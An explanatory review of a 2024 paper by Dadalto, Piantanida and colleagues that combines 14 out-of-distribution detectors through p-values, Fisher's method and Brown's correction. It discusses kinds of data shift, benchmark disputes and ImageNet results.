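# Pablo Piantanida and colleagues on combining detectors of covariate and semantic data shift

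## What data shift is and why the paper treats its forms together

Data shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs may have to work at night. A classifier trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object will eventually receive a picture of something else. Accuracy can fall in both cases, but the classifier still returns a label, often with high confidence. Researchers have therefore built many detectors, which use a trained classifier's response to an input to estimate whether the input resembles the training data.

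No detector works best on every kind of input. *Combine and Conquer* (2024), by Eduardo Dadalto, Florence Alberge, Pierre Duhamel and Pablo Piantanida, examines whether a group of detectors does better than its members. The first three work at laboratories of Université Paris-Saclay, and Piantanida works at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and France's CNRS. The team converts the outputs of 14 detectors into p-values (the share of ordinary inputs that score as low or lower) and merges these with Fisher's method, a rule from the 1920s for pooling separate tests. They claim that the merged test is more robust than single detectors, both on images of unfamiliar classes and on images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

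Two years earlier, Piantanida had placed the problem in a wider programme in a lecture at a Paris-Saclay workshop. The slides, Piantanida (2022), *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, have a part headed "Critical Problems in Safety AI", followed by three strands of work: catching a classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs, detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, and resisting inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the model. Piantanida asked how to measure uncertainty from a model's predictions and how to detect the uncertainty that data drift introduces. The 2024 paper addresses the second question. It also extends the work to gradual drift over time, which the slides list as ongoing work, and its 14 detectors include two from the slides, Doctor and Igeood.

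### The kinds of shift

Write p for the distribution of the training data, meaning pairs of an image x and its correct label y, and q for the distribution in use. In-distribution data come from p. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution, though most benchmarks use the term more narrowly, for images of classes the classifier never learned. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

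q(x, y) = q(y | x) q(x) = q(x | y) q(y),

and the usual names for shifts follow from which factor changes.

Semantic shift, which Dadalto and colleagues call novelty shift, is the appearance of new classes or concepts. For example, a classifier may have learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. If it is given a photograph of a plant species that is not among them, it will label the plant incorrectly because it can only choose from those categories.

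Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the classes stay the same. Piantanida and colleagues give the example of drawings in place of natural photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness differ. Each input still has a correct class, which the classifier may or may not predict.

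Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. If a classifier is less accurate on foxes than on dogs, its overall accuracy drops when the share of fox pictures grows, even though each picture looks normal. Dadalto and colleagues define label shift but run no experiments on it.

Some shifts do no damage. A slight blur, for example, changes the images but may leave every prediction the same. The authors call this a virtual shift and describe it as a change in q(x) that leaves q(y | x) unchanged. That description is incomplete, because Piantanida's slides define covariate shift in general by the same condition. The correct label for a dog is "dog" in both a drawing and a photograph, but whether a shift from one to the other does harm depends on the classifier. A batch of drawings that is harmless for one network can cause serious errors in another.

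### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a score s(x, f) from an input x and the trained classifier f. In this paper, a low score means that the input is untrustworthy. The simplest example is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. The user picks a threshold γ and rejects every input that scores γ or less. A common choice of γ keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs, so the detector still rejects one in twenty of them.

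Researchers usually compare detectors with AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. For example, if three in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3, the in-distribution image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC uses only the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't help in choosing γ. Its value also depends on which images a benchmark's designers count as in-distribution, which is the subject of the dispute described below.

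The detectors fall into three main families:

- Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's output, either the probabilities or the raw class scores (logits) behind them. MSP and the Energy score belong here.
- Feature-based detectors use the network's internal representation of the image. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from that representation to the typical representation of each known class, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples.
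- Mixed detectors, such as ReAct, VIM and Igeood, draw on both.

All 14 detectors in the paper attach to a finished classifier and need no retraining.

### One formula for every shift

The authors describe the data in use as a mixture:

q(x, y) = (1 − β) p(x, y) + β v(x, y).

Here v is an unknown distribution that differs from p, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of data that comes from v. When β = 0 there is no shift, when β = 0.1 about 100 images in a run of 1,000 come from v, and when β = 1 they all do. The only condition on v is that its distance from p, ½∫|p − v|, is at least δ. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Piantanida's slides already contain the idea, with a hidden variable that marks each input as in- or out-of-distribution.

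The authors test only whether inputs still come from p, without estimating β or v, so every detector becomes a statistical test of that one hypothesis. For a single image, the test is one-sided, and a low enough score counts as evidence against p. For a window (a batch of consecutive inputs), the detector scores every image and compares the batch with a reference window of known in-distribution images. It does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves of scores. If 20% of the reference scores lie below 0.5 and 70% of the new ones do, the gap is at least 0.5. The user needs no correct labels for the new images, which matters because labels tend to arrive late or never.

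Testing a window of images together can detect a shift that testing each image separately would miss. If every score in the window is slightly low, no single image may cross the threshold, but the distribution of scores has still moved. However, the test uses only the scores, so it misses any shift that leaves their distribution unchanged.

Since v can be anything, the formula covers both photographs of unknown plants and cartoons of known animals. The argument for a single framework is that the operator does not choose which of these inputs the classifier receives.

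The case for combining detectors is that each score gives only a partial view. The best possible test between two distributions requires knowing both (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), but here v is unknown and p is hard to estimate for data as complicated as images. Dadalto and colleagues therefore expect different detectors to make mistakes on different inputs. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) supports this well. It found no single best method among some 40. On the harder unknown classes, KNN beat ReAct by 90.6% to 87.1% AUROC with a classifier trained on the small CIFAR-10 image set, but lost by 71.1% to 77.4% with one trained on ImageNet.

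Photographs of skin lesions with pen marks on them provide a sharper example. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted the marks by colour. With one of their networks, the Mahalanobis detector reached 80.0% AUROC on red ink, which resembles the lesions, while MSP reached 60.1%. On green, purple and black ink, Mahalanobis fell to 52.4%, barely above chance, while MSP stayed at 59.8%. The better detector therefore depends on the ink colour, which is not known when the detector is chosen.

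An earlier study, *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, also combined complementary detectors because the type of shift is often unknown in practice. Later, in *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested detectors on images altered to fool the classifier. Several strong detectors performed close to chance on at least one of four networks, and where they failed differed from one detector to the next. Gursoy and Mansard also respond by merging several signals. Merging helps only where the detectors' errors differ, so it cannot catch a shift that all of them miss.

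### Whether covariate shift should raise an alarm

A framework that accepts any v counts a cartoon of a dog as shifted data even if the classifier correctly labels it "dog". Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) object to this in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector that rejects familiar objects in a new style works against the classifier it is meant to protect. Their "full-spectrum" benchmarks count restyled images of known classes as in-distribution, so a good detector should accept them.

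Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this change on a classifier trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In the conventional test, MSP separated those digits from the images of another collection, notMNIST, with an AUROC of 88.8%. When they added digits from two other sources to the in-distribution side, the figure fell to 32.5%, well below chance, because MSP tended to rate the unfamiliar digits as more anomalous than the notMNIST images. They also built a score from simple statistics of the network's first layer, which capture image style and almost nothing of the content, and it reached 99.8% on the conventional test. A detector that uses almost no information about what a picture shows could therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark meant to measure the recognition of new classes.

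OpenOOD v1.5 applies the same rule to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues count corrupted images (ImageNet-C), restyled ones (ImageNet-R) and newly collected ones (ImageNet-V2) as in-distribution, and most detectors then lose more than ten points of AUROC on the harder unknown classes. They call flagging such images "not ideal" for two reasons. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Flagging also discards correct predictions, since a flagged answer is normally withheld or treated as unreliable.

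Their position has a weakness, however. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 54.4% on the enlarged in-distribution set, so a detector scores better on the benchmark for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong. Their formal definition of OOD data is also hard to reconcile with the rule. It covers any distribution concentrated where the training distribution has almost no mass. Taken literally, it would include cartoons if the training set contains only photographs.

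Anthony and colleagues argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the visual cues on which a decision depends, making the task ill-posed even though the classes have not changed. A correct label is then a matter of luck, so they think the system should still flag the image as OOD and discard the prediction as unreliable. They accept that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to images that make the task ill-posed, with no agreed boundary between them.

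Dadalto and colleagues say they aim to catch shift that lowers accuracy and to set harmless shift aside. ImageNet-R, the collection they use for covariate shift, fits that aim, since all six of their classifiers do far worse on it than on ordinary photographs. But their test does not separate harmful shift from harmless shift, because either kind violates the hypothesis being tested, that the data still come from p. Shift detectors can流 flag harmless shift in practice, at least in tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined four tabular datasets in which the loss of accuracy stayed below a harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points. Five standard shift detectors, including KNN, Mahalanobis, Energy and MSP, still separated old data from new with an AUROC of 90% or more.

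Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose a rule that stays closer to the aim. They would reject an image if, and only if, the deployed classifier gets it wrong. This means rejecting every image of an unknown class, since no answer to it can be right, but rejecting a drawing only when the classifier mislabels it. On this view, the rival rule of accepting all restyled images assumes that the classifier never errs on them, and the rule of rejecting them all assumes that it always does. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts much the same goal and calls it failure detection. This goal is more sensible, but it is broader than that of Dadalto and colleagues because it also requires rejecting ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels, a problem they leave to separate research.

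Using the classifier's own output to detect shift has a deeper problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that a well-designed model should make sensible predictions under mild covariate shift, which conflicts with using those predictions to signal the shift. The better a classifier handles drawings, the less its confidence should reveal that they are drawings. This is a problem for someone who wants to know that the camera has changed, though not for someone who cares only about accuracy.

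The second objection of Zhang and colleagues, that a flag discards good predictions, also depends on what the alarm is for. It is strongest when a detector rejects images one at a time. Dadalto and colleagues report their covariate results on windows, where an alarm can prompt an engineer to look at the incoming data. A false alarm then takes some of the engineer's time but doesn't discard correct predictions.

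Dadalto and colleagues also describe their experiments as "full-spectrum", but they mean that the experiments cover single images, separate windows and continuous streams. Unlike OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmark, they do not count restyled images as in-distribution. A detector that ranked every cartoon below every photograph would score 100% on their test of covariate shift but would be penalised for this on OpenOOD's benchmark, so results from the two are not comparable.

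## How the method turns many detector scores into one test

Dadalto and colleagues call their 2024 paper "a meta-analysis" in its subtitle. The term usually means a statistical review of many published studies, but they borrow only the statistics. A researcher with five small trials of the same drug can pool their p-values to reach one conclusion, and the team treats the scores that 14 detectors give to one image as if they were the results of 14 trials.

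### Why not average the scores

Detectors score on different scales. MSP stays between 0 and 1, while a Mahalanobis distance can reach the hundreds, so the Mahalanobis distance would almost entirely determine the average of the two.

Rescaling solves part of the problem. Subtracting each detector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives all the scores the same centre and spread, but it does not change the shape of their distributions. One score may have a long tail and another several peaks, so a value two standard deviations below the mean could be a one-in-a-hundred event for one detector and one-in-ten for another. Min–max scaling, which sends the lowest known score to 0 and the highest to 1, depends entirely on the two most extreme images. A model could learn how to weight the detectors, but it would need representative examples of OOD data, which users rarely have.

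Adding scores can fail even when their scales match. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two independent scores that both follow a standard normal distribution on ordinary inputs. If a shift raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as before, so a test on the sum flags shifted inputs no more often than ordinary ones. If the shift moves both scores in the same direction, the sum works better than testing each score separately, but the user doesn't know in advance which case will arise. In the experiments of Dadalto and colleagues, simple averages of rescaled scores came close to their own method in accuracy, so part of the reason to use p-values is that their meaning is clearer.

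### From scores to p-values

Before deployment, the user runs the classifier and all k detectors on a reference set of r in-distribution images and stores the scores. The p-value that detector i gives to a new image x is then

pᵢ = (number of reference scores ≤ sᵢ(x)) / r.

If 20 of 1,000 reference images scored as low as the new one, the p-value is 0.02. Statisticians call this step quantile normalization. It removes the units and shape of the detector's original score distribution, because in-distribution images produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with any detector.

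The estimate is noisy for small p-values, which matter most. With 1,000 reference images, a true p-value of 0.02 will usually come out between 0.011 and 0.029. The formula also gives a p-value of 0 to any image that scores below the whole reference set. The next step takes the logarithm of each p-value, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single detector could force an alarm whatever the other 13 scores were. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, prevent this by adding 1 to both the count and the size of the reference set, as do Magesh and colleagues. The smallest possible p-value with 1,000 reference images is then 1/1,001.

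Held-out images are a safer reference set than training images. Dadalto and colleagues allow a sample from either the training or the validation set, but Haroush and colleagues point out that a network's weights depend on its training images, so using those images as the reference breaks the guarantee on false alarms. ResNet-50, a standard image network and one of the six classifiers in the 2024 paper, labels 87.5% of its training images correctly but only 76.1% of the validation images. If it is also more confident on the training images, a reference set drawn from them will make ordinary new images look suspicious.

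### Fisher's method

Fisher's method combines the k p-values into one statistic:

T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

Small p-values have large negative logarithms, so a large T is evidence of shift. If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum of k independent terms of this kind follows one with 2k degrees of freedom. The user can therefore look up how often an in-distribution image would produce a T at least as large as the one observed. The user can then flag an image when T exceeds a threshold that, for example, only 5% of in-distribution images would exceed. The inequality in the paper's printed decision rule is reversed and would flag small values of T.

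Suppose three detectors give an image p-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50.

| p-value | −2 ln p |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Sum (T) | 13.8 |

With three detectors there are 6 degrees of freedom, and the 5% threshold is 12.6. The image's T exceeds it, with a combined p-value of about 0.032. More than half of T comes from the detector with the lowest p-value. Dadalto and colleagues give this sensitivity to the smallest p-value as a reason for choosing Fisher's method.

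That sensitivity weakens as more detectors are added. Haroush and colleagues warn that each detector that finds nothing unusual adds noise to the sum and makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose there are 14 detectors and 1,000 reference images. If one detector gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001, and the other 13 contribute their average of 2 each, T is about 39.8, just short of the 5% threshold of 41.3 for 14 independent detectors. Without the added 1 in the p-value formula, that detector's p-value would be 0 and T would be infinite, so it could trigger an alarm on its own.

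### Correcting for detectors that agree

The p-values are not independent, although the calculation so far assumes they are. All the detectors score the same image using the same classifier, and several use the same output probabilities or logits. An ordinary image that scores low on MSP will probably score low on Energy too, so Fisher's method counts much of the same evidence twice.

In the extreme case, three detectors are exact copies of one another, and each gives a p-value of 0.10. T is again 13.8 and the uncorrected p-value is again 0.032, but the correct p-value is 0.10 because the copies add no information.

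Dadalto and colleagues use a correction that Morton Brown published in 1975. It replaces the chi-squared distribution with a stretched version, c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, where

c = Var(T) / (2 · mean(T)) and k′ = 2 · mean(T)² / Var(T).

With these values, the stretched distribution has the same mean and variance as T on in-distribution data. Correlation between detectors leaves the mean at 2k but raises the variance above 4k, its value when the detectors are independent. For the three identical detectors, the variance is 36 instead of 12, so c = 3 and k′ = 2, and the corrected p-value is exactly 0.10.

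In the worked example with p-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, suppose instead that the three terms have an average correlation of 0.5, which doubles the variance from 12 to 24. Then c = 24/12 = 2 and k′ = 72/24 = 3. Dividing 13.8 by 2 gives 6.9, which a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds about 7.5% of the time. The combined p-value therefore rises from 0.032 to about 0.075, and the image is no longer flagged at the 5% level. A user who ignored the correlation and kept the threshold at 12.6 would flag nearly 10% of ordinary images instead of 5%.

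The correction matters more as the number of detectors grows. If 14 detectors had the same average correlation of 0.5, c would be 7.5 and k′ about 3.7. Two independent detectors have 4 degrees of freedom, so for this purpose the 14 would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The uncorrected threshold would flag roughly one ordinary image in five.

### Stouffer's method as an alternative

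The paper's appendix describes a second way to combine the p-values, Stouffer's method. It converts each p-value into a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The p-values 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 become −2.05, −1.28 and 0. The method then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by √k, a step missing from the printed formula. The result is −1.93, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.027.

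Hartung's correction adjusts this result for correlation. With equal weights, it divides the sum of the z-scores by √(k(1 − ρ) + k²ρ), where ρ is a single correlation shared by all pairs of detectors. To estimate ρ, the user computes the variance of each reference image's z-scores across detectors, averages it over the images, and subtracts the average from 1. If the detectors nearly always agree, the variance is close to 0 and ρ is close to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the p-value in the example rises from 0.027 to 0.087. Hartung's correction changes the statistic, while Brown's changes the distribution used to judge it. Both lead to the same decision in this example.

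The two methods differ more when detectors disagree. If one detector gives a p-value of 0.02 and another gives 0.98, the z-scores cancel in Stouffer's method and the combined p-value is 0.50. Fisher's method gives about 0.097, because a very high p-value does little to offset a very low one. Fisher's method is therefore the better choice if the main worry is a shift that only a few detectors pick up, but it is also more sensitive to a detector that gives spuriously low p-values.

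### Whether the false-alarm rate can be trusted

Dadalto and colleagues say the combined score is easy to interpret because its distribution on in-distribution data is known in advance. A user who wants 5% false alarms can calculate the threshold from a formula. If the score is calibrated as claimed, that threshold should flag 5% of in-distribution images.

AUROC cannot show whether Brown's correction is accurate, because it measures only how the images are ordered. The correction divides every image's T by the same constant and maps the result through a fixed curve, which never changes that order. Fisher's method therefore has the same AUROC with or without the correction, as the paper notes, and even a badly wrong correction would leave it unchanged.

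The paper's direct evidence is a plot that compares the combined statistic on in-distribution data with the theoretical curve. The plot uses three detectors, while the main experiments use 14. The correction matches only the mean and variance, so the actual and theoretical distributions can still differ in the tail, where an alarm threshold lies.

A simpler way to set the threshold is to compute T for held-out in-distribution images and pick the value that 5% of them exceed. Haroush and colleagues do this with their final statistic. This method accounts for the correlation between detectors without a formula, because the correlation already affects the values of T computed from those images. Brown's formula has an advantage at very low false-alarm rates, because it can give a threshold for a rate of one in 100,000, which 1,000 images are too few to estimate. But that threshold is an extrapolation,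 and it depends on the tail of the curve, which the correction does not fit.

If the reference set used to measure the threshold happens to contain too few odd-looking images, the true false-alarm rate will be higher than intended. A guarantee that holds on average over all possible reference sets doesn't protect a user who has drawn an unlucky one. Magesh and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. If the reference set is large enough, their false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level with high probability for the particular set in use, however the detectors depend on one another.

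Their rule sorts the K p-values and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

α i / (C · K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin, which the user can shrink by collecting more reference images. The guarantee requires strict limits. With three detectors and α = 5%, the limits are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 even if ε is almost zero, so the p-values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 raise no alarm. When Magesh and colleagues measured false alarms with two networks and two image collections, the rate stayed below the bound each time. It was close to the bound in some cases and well below it in others, where the rule was stricter than necessary.

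Fisher's method is also not always the most sensitive rule. It is asymptotically optimal for combining independent tests, but detectors attached to the same classifier are not independent. Another option is a generalized likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the scores fit the in-distribution hypothesis with how well they fit the best-fitting alternative hypothesis. A test of this type has outperformed the methods of Fisher, Stouffer and Simes on detectors built with contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. The test also includes a way to guarantee its false-alarm rate from a finite validation set.

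### Earlier work and the claim to be first

Dadalto and colleagues write that, as far as they know, they are the first to use meta-analysis methods to detect OOD data and data shift. Read literally, the claim is wrong, because at least three teams had already combined p-values to detect OOD data.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, applied Fisher's method itself to generative models, which learn how probable an image is instead of which class it belongs to. They combined two scores. One measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from its usual value, and the other measures how sensitive that log-likelihood is to changes in the model's parameters. They trained models on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. With one model, the separate scores reached AUROCs of 83.1% and 88.2%,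 and the combination reached 93.7%. With another, the first score did slightly worse than chance, at 48.1%, and the combination reached 86.0%, below the 91.1% of the better score alone, so with only two detectors Fisher's method did not prevent a failing one from lowering performance.

Bergamin and colleagues also plotted their combined statistic against the chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and found a good match, which they took as a sign that their two scores were independent. They cited Brown's work on dependent tests but did not need its correction. They tested images one at a time and in pairs, a small step towards testing whole windows.

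Haroush and colleagues combined p-values from within a single network. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each with many channels that respond to different visual patterns. Their method converts the strongest response in each channel into a p-value. It then merges the channels of each layer with Simes's rule, which sorts the p-values, multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank, and keeps the smallest result. Finally, it merges the layers with Fisher's method. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method caught 96.4% of OOD images on average over a standard set of benchmarks. Swapping the two rules lowered the figure to 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that an anomaly may show in only a few channels of a layer but tends to carry through many layers, so Fisher's method suits the layers because it adds up evidence.

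Of these three teams, Dadalto and colleagues discuss only Haroush's. They object that the method depends on the architecture of convolutional networks and does not account for correlation between the tests. The second objection is only partly fair. Haroush and colleagues calibrate the final statistic on held-out images, so correlation does not distort their false-alarm rate. It can still cause missed detections, and Haroush and colleagues blame it for weaker results on DenseNet, a network whose layers reuse one another's features. They also note that their framework can combine several separate detectors while controlling false alarms.

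The earlier work closest to the 2024 paper is a journal article by Magesh and colleagues, *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (2023). They combined up to 11 scores of three types: Mahalanobis distances from several layers, scores based on correlations between features (Gram scores), and the Energy score. They tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 against four collections of unfamiliar images, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Energy alone caught between 42.4% and 96.9% of the OOD images, depending on the collection, while the combination caught between 94.6% and 97.8%. Dadalto and colleagues made the same argument a year later, that combining scores makes detection more robust.

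The claim is hardly stronger for data shift in general, because the ensemble in *Ensembling Shift Detectors* already combined statistical tests, with each test's significance level tuned to the dataset.

The method is still new in a narrower sense, because none of these earlier studies merged as many as 14 published detectors with Fisher's method and Brown's correction, or applied one such combination to single images, windows and streams under both semantic and covariate shift. P-values, Fisher's method and the pooling of unlike detectors were all in use before. Dadalto and colleagues add a broader and simpler procedure, which accepts any detector that produces a score and needs no access to the network's layers beyond what that detector itself requires.

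## Results on single images from unknown classes

Dadalto and colleagues first tested their combined score on the field's standard problem, picking out single images of classes the classifier never learned. They report the results mainly as AUROC.

### The benchmark

Three of the six ImageNet classifiers are ResNets of different sizes, and three are Vision Transformers (ViTs), a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The 50,000 ImageNet test images are the in-distribution data, and the unfamiliar images come from eight other collections.

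Five of these sets are "far" from ImageNet in content: textures, natural scenes such as swamps and courtyards, 110 classes of plants (iNaturalist), varied objects from the web (OpenImage-O), and the categories of the larger ImageNet-21K that are least related to the 1,000 known ones (SSB-Easy). Three are "near": the most closely related categories of ImageNet-21K (SSB-Hard), further plant species, and 64 hand-picked categories (NINCO). The team used cleaned versions, which exclude images of ImageNet classes that had been included by accident. In an uncleaned set, a detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong.

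The four authors had published one of the 14 detectors, Igeood, in 2022. Piantanida and other colleagues had developed another, Doctor, to catch a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. On ResNet-50, Igeood ranked sixth of the 14 and Doctor ninth, so the case for combining detectors does not depend on the authors' own.

### ResNet-50

Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the detectors' p-values, had the highest average on ResNet-50. The table compares it with five of the single detectors. MaxCos measures the angle between an image's features and a typical direction for each class. ReAct clips unusually strong activations before it computes the Energy score. RMD, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class.

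| AUROC, % | Average of eight sets | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8 | 75.8 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| MaxCos | 88.4 | 69.6 | 82.7 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| ReAct | 87.4 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| RMD | 83.5 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| KNN | 83.4 | 64.3 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 60.0 | 88.4 |

Fisher's method beats MaxCos, the best single detector, by 1.4 points. In 1,000 random pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, it would put about 14 more in the right order. The gain is small, but nobody knew before the test that MaxCos would come first. A user who picked one of the 14 detectors at random could expect their average score of 83.7%, which is about six points below Fisher's method.

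Fisher's method is also more consistent across datasets than the single detectors. RMD is the best single detector on SSB-Hard but the worst of all 14 on textures. KNN is second on textures and twelfth on SSB-Hard. Even MaxCos drops to tenth on SSB-Hard. Compared with the single detectors, Fisher's method ranks first on four of the eight sets and second, third, fourth and fourth on the others. The authors' claim that it stays in the top four "in all cases" is therefore correct if it is compared only with single detectors. If the other rules for combining p-values are included, it ranks sixth on textures.

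### How much the statistics add

Much of this gain comes from combining detectors rather than from the choice of rule. Dadalto and colleagues also rescaled each score to the same mean and spread and took a plain average, without p-values or logarithms. That average reached 89.3%, which is 0.9 points above MaxCos, compared with 1.4 points for Fisher's method.

The last half point comes from the logarithm, which gives more weight to the detectors that rate an image as most unusual. Averaging the p-values without it also gives 89.3%, so converting scores to p-values does not improve the ordering by itself. Too much weight on those detectors is harmful: using only the smallest p-value gives 88.5%. Using only the largest p-value, which requires every detector to rate the image as unusual, gives 86.5%, worse than MaxCos or ReAct alone.

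A difference of half a point is too small to decide which rule to choose, especially as the team gives no margins of error for these averages. A user who only wants a good ranking could use the plain average.

### A different network, a different winner

The order changes on ViT-L-16, the largest of the transformers, where Mahalanobis comes first with an average of 96.8%, followed by ViM with 96.6%. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features are from the main directions of the training data. Fisher's method ties with RMD for third place at 96.1% and does not come first on any of the eight sets.

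Mahalanobis had been the worst detector on ResNet-50 by 13 points. DICE, which discards some of the weights in the classifier's last layer, moved in the opposite direction, falling from fourth place on ResNet-50 to last on ViT-L-16, where it scored 76.3%. Rankings also reverse within a single collection, as on Places, where ReAct is the best single detector with ResNet-50 and the worst with ViT-L-16.

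These results support combining detectors as protection against choosing a bad one. No single detector in the pool beats Fisher's method on both networks, which matters to a user who must choose a method before knowing which of the two it will be used on. Mahalanobis is 0.7 points better than Fisher's method on the transformer but 20 points worse on the ResNet. MaxCos is worse on both, by 1.2 and 1.4 points. ReAct is also worse on both, though by only 0.2 points on the transformer.

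Combining detectors guards against relying on a poor one, but it can perform worse than the best single detectors, as it does on ViT-L-16. When two or three detectors are excellent, the other 11 or 12 mostly weaken the combined result. A user with good reason to trust Mahalanobis on a particular network would do better to use it alone. The results therefore do not show that the combination is best everywhere, and Dadalto and colleagues themselves write that no detector or combination rule is superior in every case.

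### Repairing the unstable detector

If a detector fails for a known reason, it may be better to repair it than to rely on other detectors to compensate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found such a reason for the failures of the Mahalanobis detector. The detector treats the training images of each class as a cloud of points in the network's feature space. It gives each cloud its own centre but assumes that all the clouds are Gaussian and have the same shape. In many networks this assumption fails because the feature vectors vary in length far more than it allows, both within a class and between classes.

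The length then distorts the score, because long vectors tend to get large distances and short ones small distances, whether or not the image belongs to a known class. Müller and Hein demonstrated this on a transformer called SwinV2 by rescaling the feature vectors of unfamiliar images without changing their direction. The detector detected every unfamiliar image at twice the original length but accepted them all at half the length, and it would even accept a vector of zeros.

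Their repair is to divide each feature vector φ(x) by its length,

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

and to use φ̂ both for fitting the clouds and for scoring new images. They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar images. With a threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary images, the original detector wrongly accepted 42.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and the repaired one 34.9%. The repair helped in 41 of the 44 networks. The largest change was in a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, where the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

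Two of the three exceptions are transformers whose training already produces vectors of similar length, so they didn't need normalizing. One of these is a ViT-L-16 with an accuracy of 85.8%, the same accuracy as the one Dadalto and colleagues used in 2024. If it is the same model, as seems likely, the similar lengths explain why Mahalanobis did so well on it. Normalizing made the detector slightly worse on this model, raising the share of unfamiliar images it accepted from 21.0% to 23.9%.

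The third exception is a ResNet-50 that was trained differently from the one in the 2024 paper and has an accuracy of 80.9% instead of 76.1%. On this network, the original Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than any other existing method that Müller and Hein tested, and ReAct scored 27.6%, far below chance. On the ResNet-50 in the 2024 paper, Mahalanobis was last and ReAct second. The two teams used different image collections and may have set up the detectors differently, so only the order is worth comparing. Even so, knowing the architecture does not seem to be enough to choose a detector. None of the 14 detectors ranked single images backwards on the ResNet-50 or the ViT-L-16 in the 2024 paper, so a detector that does would be a harder test for Fisher's method.

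Mahalanobis++ is a strong alternative to combining detectors. It was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks, and it needs only one score. Müller and Hein did not compare it with Fisher's method, but they included NNGuide, which multiplies the Energy score by a nearest-neighbour score. NNGuide averaged 88.5% AUROC, better than Energy (81.5%) or KNN (86.6%) alone, while Mahalanobis++ averaged 91.2%. In that comparison, improving one detector worked better than combining two unmodified ones. The approaches are compatible, however, since Fisher's method could use the Mahalanobis++ score in place of the original Mahalanobis score.

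In the same results, Mahalanobis++ had an average AUROC of 91.2% but still let through about a third of the unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to reject one ordinary image in twenty.

### How many detectors to combine

Dadalto and colleagues tested the combination on every possible subset of their 14 detectors, more than 16,000 subsets. Performance improved with subset size, both on average and for the worst subset of each size. Removing the weakest detector did not necessarily help. These results support their advice to combine all the detectors when nothing is known about the coming shift.

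Yet the best small subsets did better than all 14 detectors combined. The best group of four, identified with hindsight, was GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos and RMD, which averaged 91.4% against 89.8% for the full pool. It contains the two best single detectors, MaxCos and ReAct, and two from the bottom five. GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradients that an image produces in the network, was the second-worst detector on its own. A weak detector can evidently be worth including if it detects images that the others miss.

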